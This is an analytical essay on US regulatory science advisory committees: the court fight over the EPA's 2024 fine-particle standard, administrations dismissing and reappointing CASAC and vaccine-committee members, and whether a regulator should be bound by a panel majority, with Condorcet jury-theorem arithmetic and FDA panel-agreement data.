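Industry groups and 25 states challenged the annual limit of 9 in *Kentucky v. EPA*. Sixteen other states, several local governments, and health and environmental groups joined the case to defend it. The EPA also defended it at oral argument in December 2024. Two months later, under the new administration and Lee Zeldin, the agency asked the court to pause the case, and later said it intended to write a replacement rule. In November 2025 it dropped that plan, called any future rulemaking "irrelevant" and asked the judges to strike down the 2024 rule.

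If the court had granted the request, the old limit of 12 µg/m³ would have returned without the EPA having to justify it. To make the same change through a new rule, the EPA would have to publish a proposal, take comments and explain why it disagreed with a committee that had unanimously found 12 inadequate. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026), an analysis from Harvard's environmental law programme, places the request in a pattern in which the administration asks courts to remove rules it no longer wants to defend.

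On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused to strike down the limit. CASAC's advice and Regan's reasons were already in the record, so the judges could rely on them even though the agency no longer did. But without the states and health groups that had joined the case, nobody would have argued for the rule.

### Judges on the law, the Administrator on the number

The EPA mainly argued that Regan had lacked the power to revise the limit when he did. The Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of the standards every five years, and its next sentence allows the Administrator to "review and revise" them "earlier or more frequently". The EPA now agreed with the challengers that an early revision also requires a thorough review. The 2024 rule came between the regular reviews, and the EPA conceded that the supplement to the science assessment was not a thorough review.

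The judges applied *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes independently instead of deferring to agencies' readings, so the EPA's new position received no deference. They noted that the sentence about early revisions does not contain the word "thorough". They also pointed to a 1970 provision, seven years older than the five-year cycle, under which standards "may be revised in the same manner as promulgated". In their view, Congress added the cycle to make the agency act regularly, and the EPA could not respond promptly to new science if every early change to one limit required a full review.

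*Loper Bright* also requires judges to respect a statute that gives a decision to an agency, and to check only that the agency stays within its limits. The level of an air standard is such a decision, so the court deferred to Regan on how to weigh the studies. *Loper Bright* thus seems to change little about the choice of number where a law clearly gives that choice to an official, and to matter more for the rules around the choice. If a case depended on whether a split committee had made a "recommendation" at all, or on which differences from its advice are "important", judges would presumably decide for themselves what those words mean and give the EPA's reading no special weight.

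The EPA and the challengers also argued that *Whitman*'s bar on considering cost covered only the choice of a new level, and that cost belonged in the earlier decision whether to revise the limit. The judges replied that considering cost at either stage would have the same forbidden effect. They rejected the states' claim that the real motive was climate policy and environmental justice. They found no sign of this in the record, and noted that nobody had accused CASAC, whose advice Regan had followed, of improper motives.

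### Why not 10?

Industry groups complained that Regan had not properly explained why he passed over 10 µg/m³, the one value that both sides of CASAC accepted. The majority had recommended 8 to 10 and the minority 10 to 11. The groups also argued that his own reasoning supported 10. The EPA had written that a limit up to 15% to 18% above the average in a study would generally keep exposures below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. Applied to the lowest average, 9.3, this gives 10.7 to 11.0, well above the limit of 9 that he chose.

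The judges answered that a limit of 10.7 at a city's worst monitor might keep the city's average at about 9.3, but people in its sootiest neighbourhoods would breathe more soot than the average. Regan had wanted the people with the highest exposure to breathe air cleaner than the average in any of the key studies, and the court held that he was entitled to aim for this. It had accepted a similar concern in 2014 for people who live near busy roads.

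The judges gave no special status to ten, the only limit both camps accepted, and there are good reasons for this. Ten was the weakest limit the majority would accept and the strictest the minority would accept, and a range does not show whether the members who recommended it thought its endpoints nearly as good as its middle or barely tolerable. A rule favouring the shared value would also let a minority pull the result to the edge of the majority's range by starting its own range there.

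There are good reasons not to favour a value just because both groups' ranges include it. Ten was the weakest limit the majority would accept and the strictest the minority would accept, and the ranges do not show whether each group thought 10 was nearly as good as the middle of its range or barely tolerable. Favouring the shared value would also let a minority pull the result to the edge of the majority's range by starting its own range there.

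### What the ruling settles for split panels

After *Kentucky*, the EPA may choose a number inside the majority's range that the minority thinks too strict, provided it explains how it read the evidence. It does not have to seek a compromise between the two sides. Although CASAC's members disagreed on the number, the judges listed their unanimous view that 12 was inadequate among the reasons that justified reversing Wheeler's decision, along with the new studies and Regan's fresh weighing of the older ones.

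The court did not have to decide whether the EPA may side with a minority of its advisers. In 2020 and 2024 the annual limit matched the advice of most committee members at the time. Regan went against a majority only on the daily limit, and the challengers attacked only the annual one. Because the court said that 9 was not the only permissible judgement, a later Administrator could probably defend 10 on the same record. Only the minority's advice would support a limit of 11, and 12 would contradict the advice of every member of the 2022 committee.

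The judges also did not need to decide whether the EPA must consult CASAC before an early revision, because Regan had consulted it. An Administrator might argue that the committee has no required role between its five-yearly reviews, but any revision must still meet the Act's health test and be adequately explained.

The 25 states object that this leaves one Administrator free to reverse another on much the same facts. They add that the D.C. Circuit has never struck down a tighter health standard on the ground that its number was unreasonable. If they are right, the court has in practice constrained the EPA mostly when the agency kept a limit that its advisers thought too weak, as with soot in 2006.

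### Since June 2026

On 28 August 2026 the business groups challenging the standard asked the Supreme Court to take the case, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, and the challenging states filed their own petition the same day. The states ask whether an early revision needs a thorough review, and whether the EPA may consider cost and feasibility in deciding to make one. They do not ask the Court to rule on the choice of 9 over 10 or on CASAC's split. While the petitions were pending, Shapiro and Burrus set out the Manhattan Institute's support for them in *Amicus Brief*. The think tank argues that many areas cannot meet the limit because wildfires produce 44% of the country's fine particles. Under the D.C. Circuit's precedents, the EPA may consider such difficulties when it enforces a standard but not when it sets one.

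The limit already applies to permits for new factories and other large projects, but states do not have to clean up existing pollution until the EPA designates the areas that fail the standard. The agency missed its February 2026 deadline for doing this. On 17 July a federal court in California ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). In September, Lotshaw reported in *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* (2026) that the EPA was appealing. States with failing areas will have 18 months after designation to submit plans. Before the delay, the State of Indiana's *2024 Annual PM2.5 Chart* (2025) put the earliest likely date for compliance at 2032.

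The EPA could still replace the limit with a new rule, and the ruling against it has made that easier. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell, noted that the current EPA can now reconsider the standard early without a thorough review (Bracewell, 2026). The agency would still have to explain why it departed from the unanimous advice of 2022, unless it first obtained different advice from a committee with different members.

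## Who appoints and removes the members: US air-quality and vaccine committees

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). In March 2026 Lee Zeldin, the EPA's Administrator, appointed seven new members, none of whom had signed the 2022 advice on soot. An Administrator who can choose the committee's members may never have to depart from its advice, and so may never have to explain a departure. Administrations of both parties have used this power over CASAC since 2017, and in 2025 the Health Secretary used it over the committee that advises on vaccines.

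### The rules on who may serve

The Clean Air Act requires at least one of CASAC's seven members to belong to the National Academy of Sciences, one to be a physician and one to represent state air pollution agencies. The EPA Administrator chooses the people for those seats and fills the other four freely. The Act does not mention specialist panels for each pollutant, although CASAC has worked with them for decades.

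The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also applies to CASAC and to most other outside groups that advise federal officials. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to the committee's functions. Agencies must also ensure that neither the appointing official nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. Committees must announce their meetings, generally hold them in public, and open their records. The Act does not protect members from removal, and under federal regulations they serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a statute or the committee's founding document provides otherwise.

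People disagree about what kind of balance the law requires in the membership of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), former EPA staff and former committee members argue that CASAC is a body of experts and does not represent interested groups, so they want a mix of disciplines such as toxicology, epidemiology and medicine. Others have read the law as requiring members from industry. If an Administrator chooses members to balance opinions about how dangerous soot is, the committee is nearly certain to split over what the limit should be.

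### The 2017 bar on grant holders

In October 2017 EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt announced that nobody who held an EPA research grant could sit on an EPA advisory committee, so scientists had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt argued that people who depend on the agency's money are not independent of it, and said that members of three committees had received some $77 million in grants over three years. The directive also called for fresh perspectives and for more members from state, tribal and local governments, whose agencies were exempt from the grant rule.

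Critics replied that the EPA pays for much of the research on air pollution, so the bar excluded many of the people who knew the subject best. It also placed no matching limit on money from the companies the EPA regulates. That autumn Pruitt appointed Tony Cox, a Denver consultant nominated by a senior executive at the US Chamber of Commerce, to chair CASAC, according to a report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Air Pollution*. Cox had worked for groups such as the American Petroleum Institute. He later said that his conclusions rested solely on the facts and data the committee had reviewed.

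There is little evidence that grants made committee members less willing to oppose the EPA. The 2006 CASAC included many academics, some of whom probably held EPA grants, and it publicly opposed the Administrator over the soot standard. Supporters of the bar could answer that they are worried about something else: researchers whose livelihoods depend on studying a pollutant will tend to find it dangerous. That is harder to rule out, but it applies to research money from any source, and the bar covered only EPA grants.

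Three federal courts ruled on the EPA's bar on grant holders in early 2020. A district judge in New York held that the agency had not adequately explained why it abandoned its long-standing practice of letting them serve, and the D.C. Circuit found much the same fault. The First Circuit, an appeals court in Boston, revived a suit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, that a lower court had ruled judges could not review. The EPA did not appeal the New York ruling, and the bar ended. By then it had been in force for more than two years, and CASAC had already given its advice on soot. The courts had mostly objected to the lack of explanation, so a later Administrator might bring the bar back with better reasons.

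### The particle panel that met anyway

Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, disbanded the specialist panel on particles in October 2018, and later described this as a way to streamline the review. Pruitt had ordered the review to finish by the end of 2020, about two years earlier than planned. Without the panel, the seven members of CASAC had to assess a very large body of research. In April 2019 they told Wheeler in a letter that they lacked the expertise to advise on whether the standards were adequate. Cox, who had no apparent wish to obstruct the review, signed the letter.

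Instead of bringing the panel back, Wheeler named a pool of consultants, whom members could question only under restrictions. Mark Frampton, a retired professor of medicine on the committee, objected that the pool had too little experience in air pollution epidemiology and that the restrictions prevented open discussion (Reilly, 2019, *EPA study rebuked in escalating clash over soot standards*). In October 2019 the committee split 4 to 2 in favour of keeping the annual limit. Frampton wrote that the evidence supported lowering it to as little as 8 µg/m³.

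In the same month, the dismissed specialists held their own meeting, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Twenty experts took part, and Chris Frey, an engineering professor who had once chaired CASAC, led the group. They agreed that the limits did not protect health, and recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 µg/m³ and a daily limit of 25 to 30 µg/m³. Because the group was no longer part of CASAC, the EPA could treat its recommendations as a public comment. The agency has to answer significant comments, but it did not have to explain a departure from the recommended range, as it would have if the range had come from CASAC.

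Two panels had therefore reviewed the same research in the same month and reached opposite conclusions about the annual limit. If the specialists had still been advising CASAC, Wheeler might well have faced the kind of near-unanimous advice that preceded the 2009 court defeat. Instead, he could quote a majority of his committee.

### Dismissing everyone in 2021

In March 2021 Regan dismissed all the members of CASAC and of the EPA's general Science Advisory Board, saying this was necessary to "reverse deficiencies" in the advisory process under his predecessors. Cox and James Boylan, a Georgia state official, were about six months into three-year terms that began in October 2020 (EPA, 2020). Both could apply again. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that Boylan and Frampton returned to the new committee and Cox did not. Regan gave the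 chair to Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician who had sat on the disbanded particle panel.

Cox and Stanley Young, a statistician whom Regan had removed from the Science Advisory Board, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. They argued that the new committees were unbalanced because no member came from the regulated industries. In early 2022 a federal judge in Washington refused to halt CASAC's work while the case continued, and in March the committee delivered its advice on soot.

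The majority recommended the same annual and daily ranges as the specialists whose panel Wheeler had disbanded. This is strong evidence that membership shaped the advice, but membership was not the only thing that had changed. New studies had appeared, and Boylan, who served in both reviews, had changed his mind about the limit of 12. Still, Frampton, the other member who stayed, had wanted a lower limit all along, and newcomers supplied most of the new majority.

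### The committee of 2026

The EPA dismissed the whole committee again a week or so after the change of administration in January 2025. The agency told members by email that it was "resetting" the membership, and a press officer said this would reverse the politicisation of the panels under the previous administration, according to Michigan Public's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees* (2025). Each side now justifies its dismissals by citing the other's. Barbara Turpin, an air pollution researcher who lost a seat, was disappointed but not surprised, since the same thing had happened in Trump's first term.

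CASAC had just begun work on ozone when its seats were left empty for more than 13 months. EPA promised rigorous and independent advice and a stronger voice for the states in *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026), and Zeldin appointed two state officials. Cox returned as chair. Young joined, as did Sabine Lange of the Texas environmental agency, who had served on the 2019 committee. One member works for the steelmaker Nucor and another for a maker of carbon black, a sooty powder used in tyres. Reilly and Guillén noted in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (2026) that no member is an academic researcher, although many academics were nominated.

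The physician's seat went to Brian Joondeph, an ophthalmologist and political commentator. Specialists in the lungs, the heart and other fields who had studied air pollution had held the seat for 50 years, Joselow (2026) reported in the *New York Times*. The appointment fits the wording of the Act, which requires only a physician. Supporters of the new committee argue that earlier ones relied on weak research. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group that has published Young's work on soot epidemiology, praised Young and Cox in *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee*.

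The new CASAC first met in public on 22 July 2026, and the EPA scheduled four more meetings by late November. Reviews of the standards for lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides are pending. The agency released a draft science assessment for nitrogen oxides five days before the first meeting, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government.

Environmental groups have reacted by accepting a delay. They had sued to make the EPA decide on nitrogen oxides and won a deadline of November 2028, but in July 2026 they agreed to move the decision into 2029, after the end of Trump's term. Ryan Maher, a lawyer for one of the groups, said they thought it better to hope for a more favourable administration (Guillén, 2026, *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump’s successor*).

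Courts may also come to trust CASAC less. The law firm Foley Hoag had long treated agreement with CASAC as "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for a rule to survive in court, but its commentary *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) suggests that repeated overhauls could make judges doubt the committee's objectivity. The firm's earlier view is too strong, since the EPA successfully defended its 2008 health standard for ozone after rejecting the committee's unanimous advice. The concern about objectivity still seems reasonable. Nobody accused CASAC of improper motives in *Kentucky*, but if an Administrator relies on the 2026 committee, its opponents probably will.

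### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Its votes count for more than CASAC's because most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to patients. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary and a long-time opponent of vaccines, removed all 17 members in June 2025, citing their financial ties to drug companies, and appointed others. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has often fought vaccine mandates, defends the removals on another ground in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*. He contends that the old members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety.

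The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and for COVID-19 shots. On 5 January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Boston blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, set aside the committee's votes, and blocked the CDC's January changes. According to Siri, the judge held that the CDC should have consulted ACIP, whose members Kennedy had picked, before making those changes.

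Judge Murphy found that Kennedy had not followed the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people for a panel of vaccine experts. Retsef Levi, one of the blocked appointees, replied in an interview that a judge was in no position to assess such qualifications. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, an article in tdefender, a newsletter of the advocacy group that Kennedy used to lead, quotes the interview. Siri blames the Justice Department, which never gave the court the members' CVs or details of their experience.

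The government appealed only the ruling on the appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, the Chief Judge of the First Circuit, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed a judge to block the appointees, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The same court had let the challenge to the EPA's grant bar proceed in 2020. A government lawyer argued that Kennedy could not safely appoint anyone else while the order stood, because the plaintiffs would go straight back to court. The appeal was still pending in November.

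ACIP last met in December 2025. The CDC has asked for new nominations, and the next meeting is due on 24 to 26 February 2027, according to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*. Regulators approved Moderna's new flu vaccine in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but under the trigger rule private insurers do not have to pay for it without an ACIP vote. Older recommendations remain in force, and Medicare, the public programme for people over 65, covers flu vaccines under a separate law. The gap in coverage therefore affects people aged 50 to 64 most, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Physicians' groups have written their own guidance on autumn shots, much as the particle experts did in 2019, but it does not oblige insurers to pay.

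The suits over CASAC in 2021 and ACIP in 2025 used the same statute, but only the second has stopped a committee. One likely reason is that Cox and Young complained that a point of view was missing among scientists whose competence was not in serious doubt, while the paediatricians challenged the members' expertise. Judges may be more willing to assess qualifications than opinions, though two district court rulings are weak evidence for that. Even when a court removes unlawful members, it can't appoint good replacements, and an empty committee may suit an official who wanted less advice.

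### Making a panel harder to remake

Anyone may nominate a candidate for CASAC, but the Administrator can ignore every nomination. Congress set a tighter rule for the EPA's pesticide panel, requiring the Administrator to choose its seven members from 12 nominees, six named by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. This stops an Administrator from picking friends, but it would protect less against a White House that wanted a particular answer, because both nominating agencies answer to the same president.

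Fixed terms did not protect members of either committee because officials could dismiss them at any time. Terms also have to be long to outlast an election. Even if CASAC's seven members served staggered seven-year terms, with one seat opening each year, a president would appoint a majority of four within a single four-year term. The current members' terms last only two years, until 2028, so the Trump administration will be able to choose the whole committee a second time.

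A rule that officials may remove members only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect, would have prevented the dismissals of 2021 and 2025. In the United States, that protection is easier to give to a panel that only advises. The Supreme Court upheld the preventive-care task force in 2025 partly because the Health Secretary can remove its members at will. It would probably have ruled otherwise if members who make binding recommendations had been removable only for cause. American law therefore tends to make members easier to dismiss the more their recommendations bind, roughly the opposite of what someone trying to limit political pressure would want.

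Protecting members from removal does not keep a committee staffed if nobody fills the seats when terms end. The terms of the EPA's advisers on children's health ran out in February 2026 and the agency appointed no successors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children’s Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). A statute could let members stay until their replacements arrive, which would remove the incentive to delay appointments.

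The fairest funding rule probably treats grants from the regulator and payments from industry alike, requiring members to disclose both publicly and to recuse themselves when they would gain from a particular answer. Banning either completely would shrink a small pool of experts. Recusal is hard to apply, however, when a member's employer emits the pollutant under review, because almost any change in the limit affects the employer.

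Specialist panels are the easiest part to protect, since Congress would only have to write them into the Act. Wheeler could dissolve the particle panel because no law required it. Congress did create a pool of 60 scientists to help the pesticide panel with its reviews. Former CASAC members asked the EPA in July 2026 for panels on lead, ozone and nitrogen dioxide, but they could cite only past practice.

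## Whether a panel majority should bind the regulator

Rules about who sits on a panel matter only to the extent that the panel's votes affect the regulator's decision. Under the duty to explain, a regulator can reject its experts' advice and defend the decision with its own reading of the science, which US judges usually accept if it is careful enough. Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *The Parliament of the Experts* (2009) that regulators should have less freedom on questions of fact, and should normally follow the majority of their panel even when they think it is wrong.

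### Reasons about the science and reasons about the panel

Vermeule's rule covers facts, causes and predictions, such as whether soot at 10 µg/m³ shortens lives. He argues that, on these questions, a majority vote of experts is on average more likely to be right than the head of the agency, so the agency should follow the majority, or at any rate a supermajority, unless it has a "second-order" reason not to.

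A first-order reason to reject the panel's vote concerns the scientific question itself, as when the EPA argues that a study failed to adjust properly for smoking. A second-order reason concerns the panel's reliability. Its members may have money at stake, may have fallen into groupthink, or may have a poor record on similar questions. Only a second-order reason would let the regulator depart from the vote. The regulator would still decide questions of value, such as how many early deaths to tolerate.

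Vermeule's rule is stricter than US law. Under the 2013 ozone ruling, the EPA may reject advice from its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee if it gives a sound scientific reason, which is a first-order reason, meaning one about the evidence itself. The EPA kept its annual soot limit in 2006 against a panel vote of 20 to 2, and lost in court because the judges found its reading of the studies inadequate. Under Vermeule's rule, a better reading would not have been enough to justify keeping the limit.

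Vermeule would also make it easier for agencies to follow their panels. He thinks judges should generally accept "nose counting", so that an agency could defend a factual finding by pointing to the vote. But requiring an agency to explain the science also makes it check the science. In 2015 the EPA discovered that CASAC had misread a study of aspens, which was plainly a good first-order reason to disagree with the panel. An agency that only counted votes would never have noticed the mistake. Vermeule's rule can probably accommodate such a mistake once it is found, since a provable mistake is also evidence about how carefully the panel worked, and the agency could send the point back for another vote.

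### When the experts disagree

When specialists disagree, U.S. courts let an agency rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive. The number of experts on each side does not settle the matter. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a dispute over a dam in Oregon's Rogue River basin, where the Army Corps of Engineers had predicted no major effect on fish and other specialists had doubts.

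In *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Daley* (1998), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, an agency lost even though its panel was split down the middle, which by that rule ought to have made it safe whichever way it went. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to decide whether coho salmon on the Oregon coast were "threatened", meaning likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. More than a million fish had returned to spawn each year in the early 1900s, but only about 78,000 did in 1996. Most of the 16 scientists the agency had chosen to review the data thought the salmon were likely to become endangered if conditions stayed as they were. Oregon was planning to restrict fishing and reform its hatcheries, and the team was "about evenly split" on whether that would be enough. Vermeule gives the division as 8 to 8.

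The agency sided with the more optimistic scientists and did not list the salmon. The court set the decision aside, mainly because the agency had found only that the salmon would probably be all right for about two years, until Oregon adopted better habitat rules, even though its own lawyers conceded that the "foreseeable future" was more like 30 years. The record also contradicted the agency's reasons. The scientists had not assessed the state's habitat measures, and an 85-page staff analysis, finished the day before the decision, gave those measures a low chance of reversing 11 of the 17 causes of decline and a high chance of reversing none.

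The tie therefore left the agency free to decide only the point that divided the scientists. Vermeule's rule would have led to much the same result, since an even split has no majority to follow. The two rules differ when the split is lopsided. The courts' rule lets an agency side with two dissenters out of 22 if it can explain why, while Vermeule's rule forbids this unless something is wrong with the other twenty.

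### What a majority is worth

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member of a panel independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right climbs towards certainty as the panel grows. For an odd number of members *n*, that chance is

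P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Take seven members, the size of CASAC, who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that exactly four are right is 29.0%, five 26.1%, six 13.1% and all seven 2.8%. The majority is therefore right about 71% of the time.

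That figure is an average over all the votes such a panel might cast. A regulator who has seen the tally can say more. If it began with even odds between the two answers, and *a* members voted one way and *b* the other, Bayes' rule puts the odds in favour of the majority's answer at

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(*a* − *b*).

If each panel member is right 60% of the time, each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 1.5. A 4 to 3 split therefore gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which is no better than one member's opinion. A 6 to 1 split gives odds of 7.6 to 1, or 88%, and a 20 to 2 split gives almost 1,500 to 1. Only the margin counts, so a 12 to 8 vote is as strong evidence as a 4 to 0 vote.

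The same formula can include the regulator's own opinion. An Administrator who is as reliable as one panel member, and who disagrees with a 4 to 3 majority, brings the odds back to even. One who is right 80% of the time is worth about three and a half members, and could reasonably overrule a 5 to 2 majority but not a 6 to 1. Vermeule's rule in effect assumes that agency heads are seldom worth that many votes. That assumption looks safe when the head is a politician with no training in the subject. It looks less safe when the head relies on a large scientific staff, although Wheeler went against his own staff when he kept the soot limit in 2020. Either way, the arithmetic supports deferring to lopsided majorities much more strongly than to narrow ones.

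### Shared errors and chosen members

These figures depend on independence, and experts on the same subject read the same papers. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the main studies share a flaw that misleads everybody, so that each member is right only 40% of the time instead of 60%. The vote is then worth much less:

| Split | Chance the majority is right, independent members | With a one-in-five chance of a shared flaw |
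|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 60% | 56% |
| 5 to 2 | 77% | 66% |
| 6 to 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 7 to 0 | 94% | 77% |
| 20 to 2 | over 99% | 80% |

No majority on such a panel, however large, can be more than 80% likely to be right, because voting cannot establish whether the studies are flawed. The CASAC members who wanted to keep the soot limit in 2019 feared that kind of flaw. Their opponents replied that the studies were varied, in effect arguing that a shared flaw was unlikely.

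Blocs make a majority even less reliable. If five of the seven members always vote together, because they trained together or work in the same field, they contribute one opinion between them. When the other two disagree with the bloc, the vote is 5 to 2, but two independent opinions oppose the majority and only one supports it, so the majority is right only 40% of the time.

Hand-picking members is worse still, because a member who would vote the same way regardless of the evidence adds no information. Suppose an Administrator fills four of seven seats with people certain to vote to keep a limit. If the other three all vote to lower it, the panel's official vote is 4 to 3 to keep it, but the chance that keeping it is right is 23%.

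How likely a panel majority is to be right can depend heavily on who is counted. In October 2019, CASAC voted 4 to 2 to keep the soot limit. If each member is independently right 60% of the time, that majority is 69% likely to be right. Twenty specialists who met separately that month found the limit too weak. Including them makes the tally 22 to 4 against keeping the limit, and on the same assumption the new majority is over 99% likely to be right. Neither percentage is very reliable, because the twenty had deliberated together and Wheeler or his predecessor had chosen most of the four. But an Administrator who followed the official majority in 2019 would have complied fully with Vermeule's rule.

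The 60% is also a guess. Regulators have few track records to consult because nobody ever learns for certain whether 9 µg/m³ was safe enough, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. If members are right less than half the time, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and a majority is less likely to be right than a single member. Seven members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 29% of the time.

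Vermeule's exceptions for bias and groupthink answer some of these worries in principle, but someone has to decide whether an exception applies. Officials already give second-order reasons readily, as they did to justify dismissing CASAC in 2021 and again in 2025. If such reasons were the only way to reject a majority's advice, regulators would surely produce more of them, and judges would have to rule on whether each panel was biased, which they may find harder than checking whether an explanation of the science is coherent.

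### Separating facts from values

Vermeule's rule also requires someone to separate the facts in a panel's advice from the value judgments, because only the facts bind the regulator. This is hard when a member gives only a recommended number, which depends on both.

In a 1995 article on toxic chemicals, Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, named the misuse of this ambiguity the "science charade". Regulators present policy choices as if science had determined them, because judges defer to scientific findings and few officials want to announce how many cancers they consider acceptable. If regulators had to follow a panel majority on factual questions, panel members would have even more reason than the 2019 ozone ruling already gave them to present their caution as science, and a regulator who wanted a weak limit would call the disagreement a matter of values.

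Philosophers have argued over whether scientific judgements can be separated from value judgements. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because anyone who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to someone else.

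On paper, Jeffrey's answer divides the work fairly cleanly between the panel and the regulator. Suppose a panel votes 4 to 3 that soot at 10 µg/m³ does no harm, and the regulator takes the 60% from the formula at face value, which leaves a 40% chance of harm. A regulator who thinks missing a real harm is three times as bad as imposing a needless limit should act whenever the chance of harm is above 25%. The regulator can therefore accept the majority's view of the facts and still set the limit the minority wanted.

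By the same calculation, a larger majority leaves the regulator less of this freedom. To side with the minority after a 6 to 1 vote, the regulator would have to think the error the minority fears is more than 7.6 times as bad as the opposite error. After a 20 to 2 vote of independent members, it would have to think that error almost 1,500 times as bad. So even a regulator free to make its own value judgments has little room to overrule a near-unanimous panel, provided the members are independent.

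The probabilities involve judgement calls too. Before panel members can state a probability, they have to choose which studies to count and how to combine them, as Wheeler and Regan did. Asking for probabilities reduces the value judgements in the science without removing them, but it makes members say whether they disagree about the evidence or about caution.

In a later article, *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy*, Wagner (2025) argues that US administrative law lets political officials control agency scientists at every stage of their work and keep their interventions secret as internal deliberations. Public comment is supposed to catch the resulting errors, but most comments on health and environmental rules come from the regulated industry. Outside peer review does not solve this problem, because political officials also choose the reviewers. If Wagner is right, the government has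 itself given the regulator a second-order reason to doubt nearly every panel.

Wagner's remedy is for judges to defer more to agencies that choose to document why their scientific work is reliable. Ideally, work that met the highest standards of scientific integrity would earn complete deference on the facts. She expects critics to object that openness will not change how agencies behave, that companies will use the extra disclosures to sue, and that nobody will adopt the idea.

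The reward is also small. Judges already defer heavily to agencies on scientific data, as in *Kentucky v. EPA*, so an agency with something to hide would lose very little by declining the offer. The proposal would probably be effective only if judges also became more suspicious of agencies that documented nothing. Still, one advantage over Vermeule's rule is that the agency would have to show that its process was sound before it could benefit, whereas under that rule a vote would bind by default until somebody proved the panel unsound.

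### How often the FDA follows its panels

The best measurements of how regulators respond to panel votes come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. It can ask a panel of outside specialists whether the evidence supports approval, and the panel usually votes yes or no. The law does not require the FDA to follow the vote or, in most cases, to ask for one. Yet as Urfalino and Costa point out, panel members reach their advice by the classic methods of collective decision, and drug companies and watchdog groups follow the result closely.

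Under FDA guidance, members vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards. The jury theorem shows why this matters. If members who are each right 60% of the time vote one after another and the first two vote yes, a third who privately leans towards no should still vote yes, because two opinions outweigh one. So should everyone after that. A 7 to 0 vote reached this way reflects only the first two members' judgments, so yes is 69% likely to be right, against 94% if all seven had voted independently. Simultaneous voting doesn't remove all influence between members, because they have already spent hours discussing the drug together.

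Three studies have compared the votes with what the FDA did:

| Study | Period | Votes compared | FDA action matched the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008 to 2015 | 376 | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010 to 2021 | 298 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017 to 2021 | 88 | 85% |

The earliest study of how often the FDA follows its advisory committees is Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. It covers both drugs and medical devices, 298 products in all according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). Zhang told BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* that people often quoted an agreement rate above 90%, which is higher than the study found. Only 404 of the 759 committee meetings in the period studied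 included a voting question, according to Brennan (2019), *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

Agreement of 78% to 88% between panel votes and FDA decisions is high, but some of it would happen by chance, because most votes are favourable and the FDA approves most of the drugs that reach a panel. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 207 votes on new drugs that no later vote had replaced. The FDA matched 88% of these votes, compared with the roughly 62% it would have matched if it had approved the same share of drugs while ignoring the votes.

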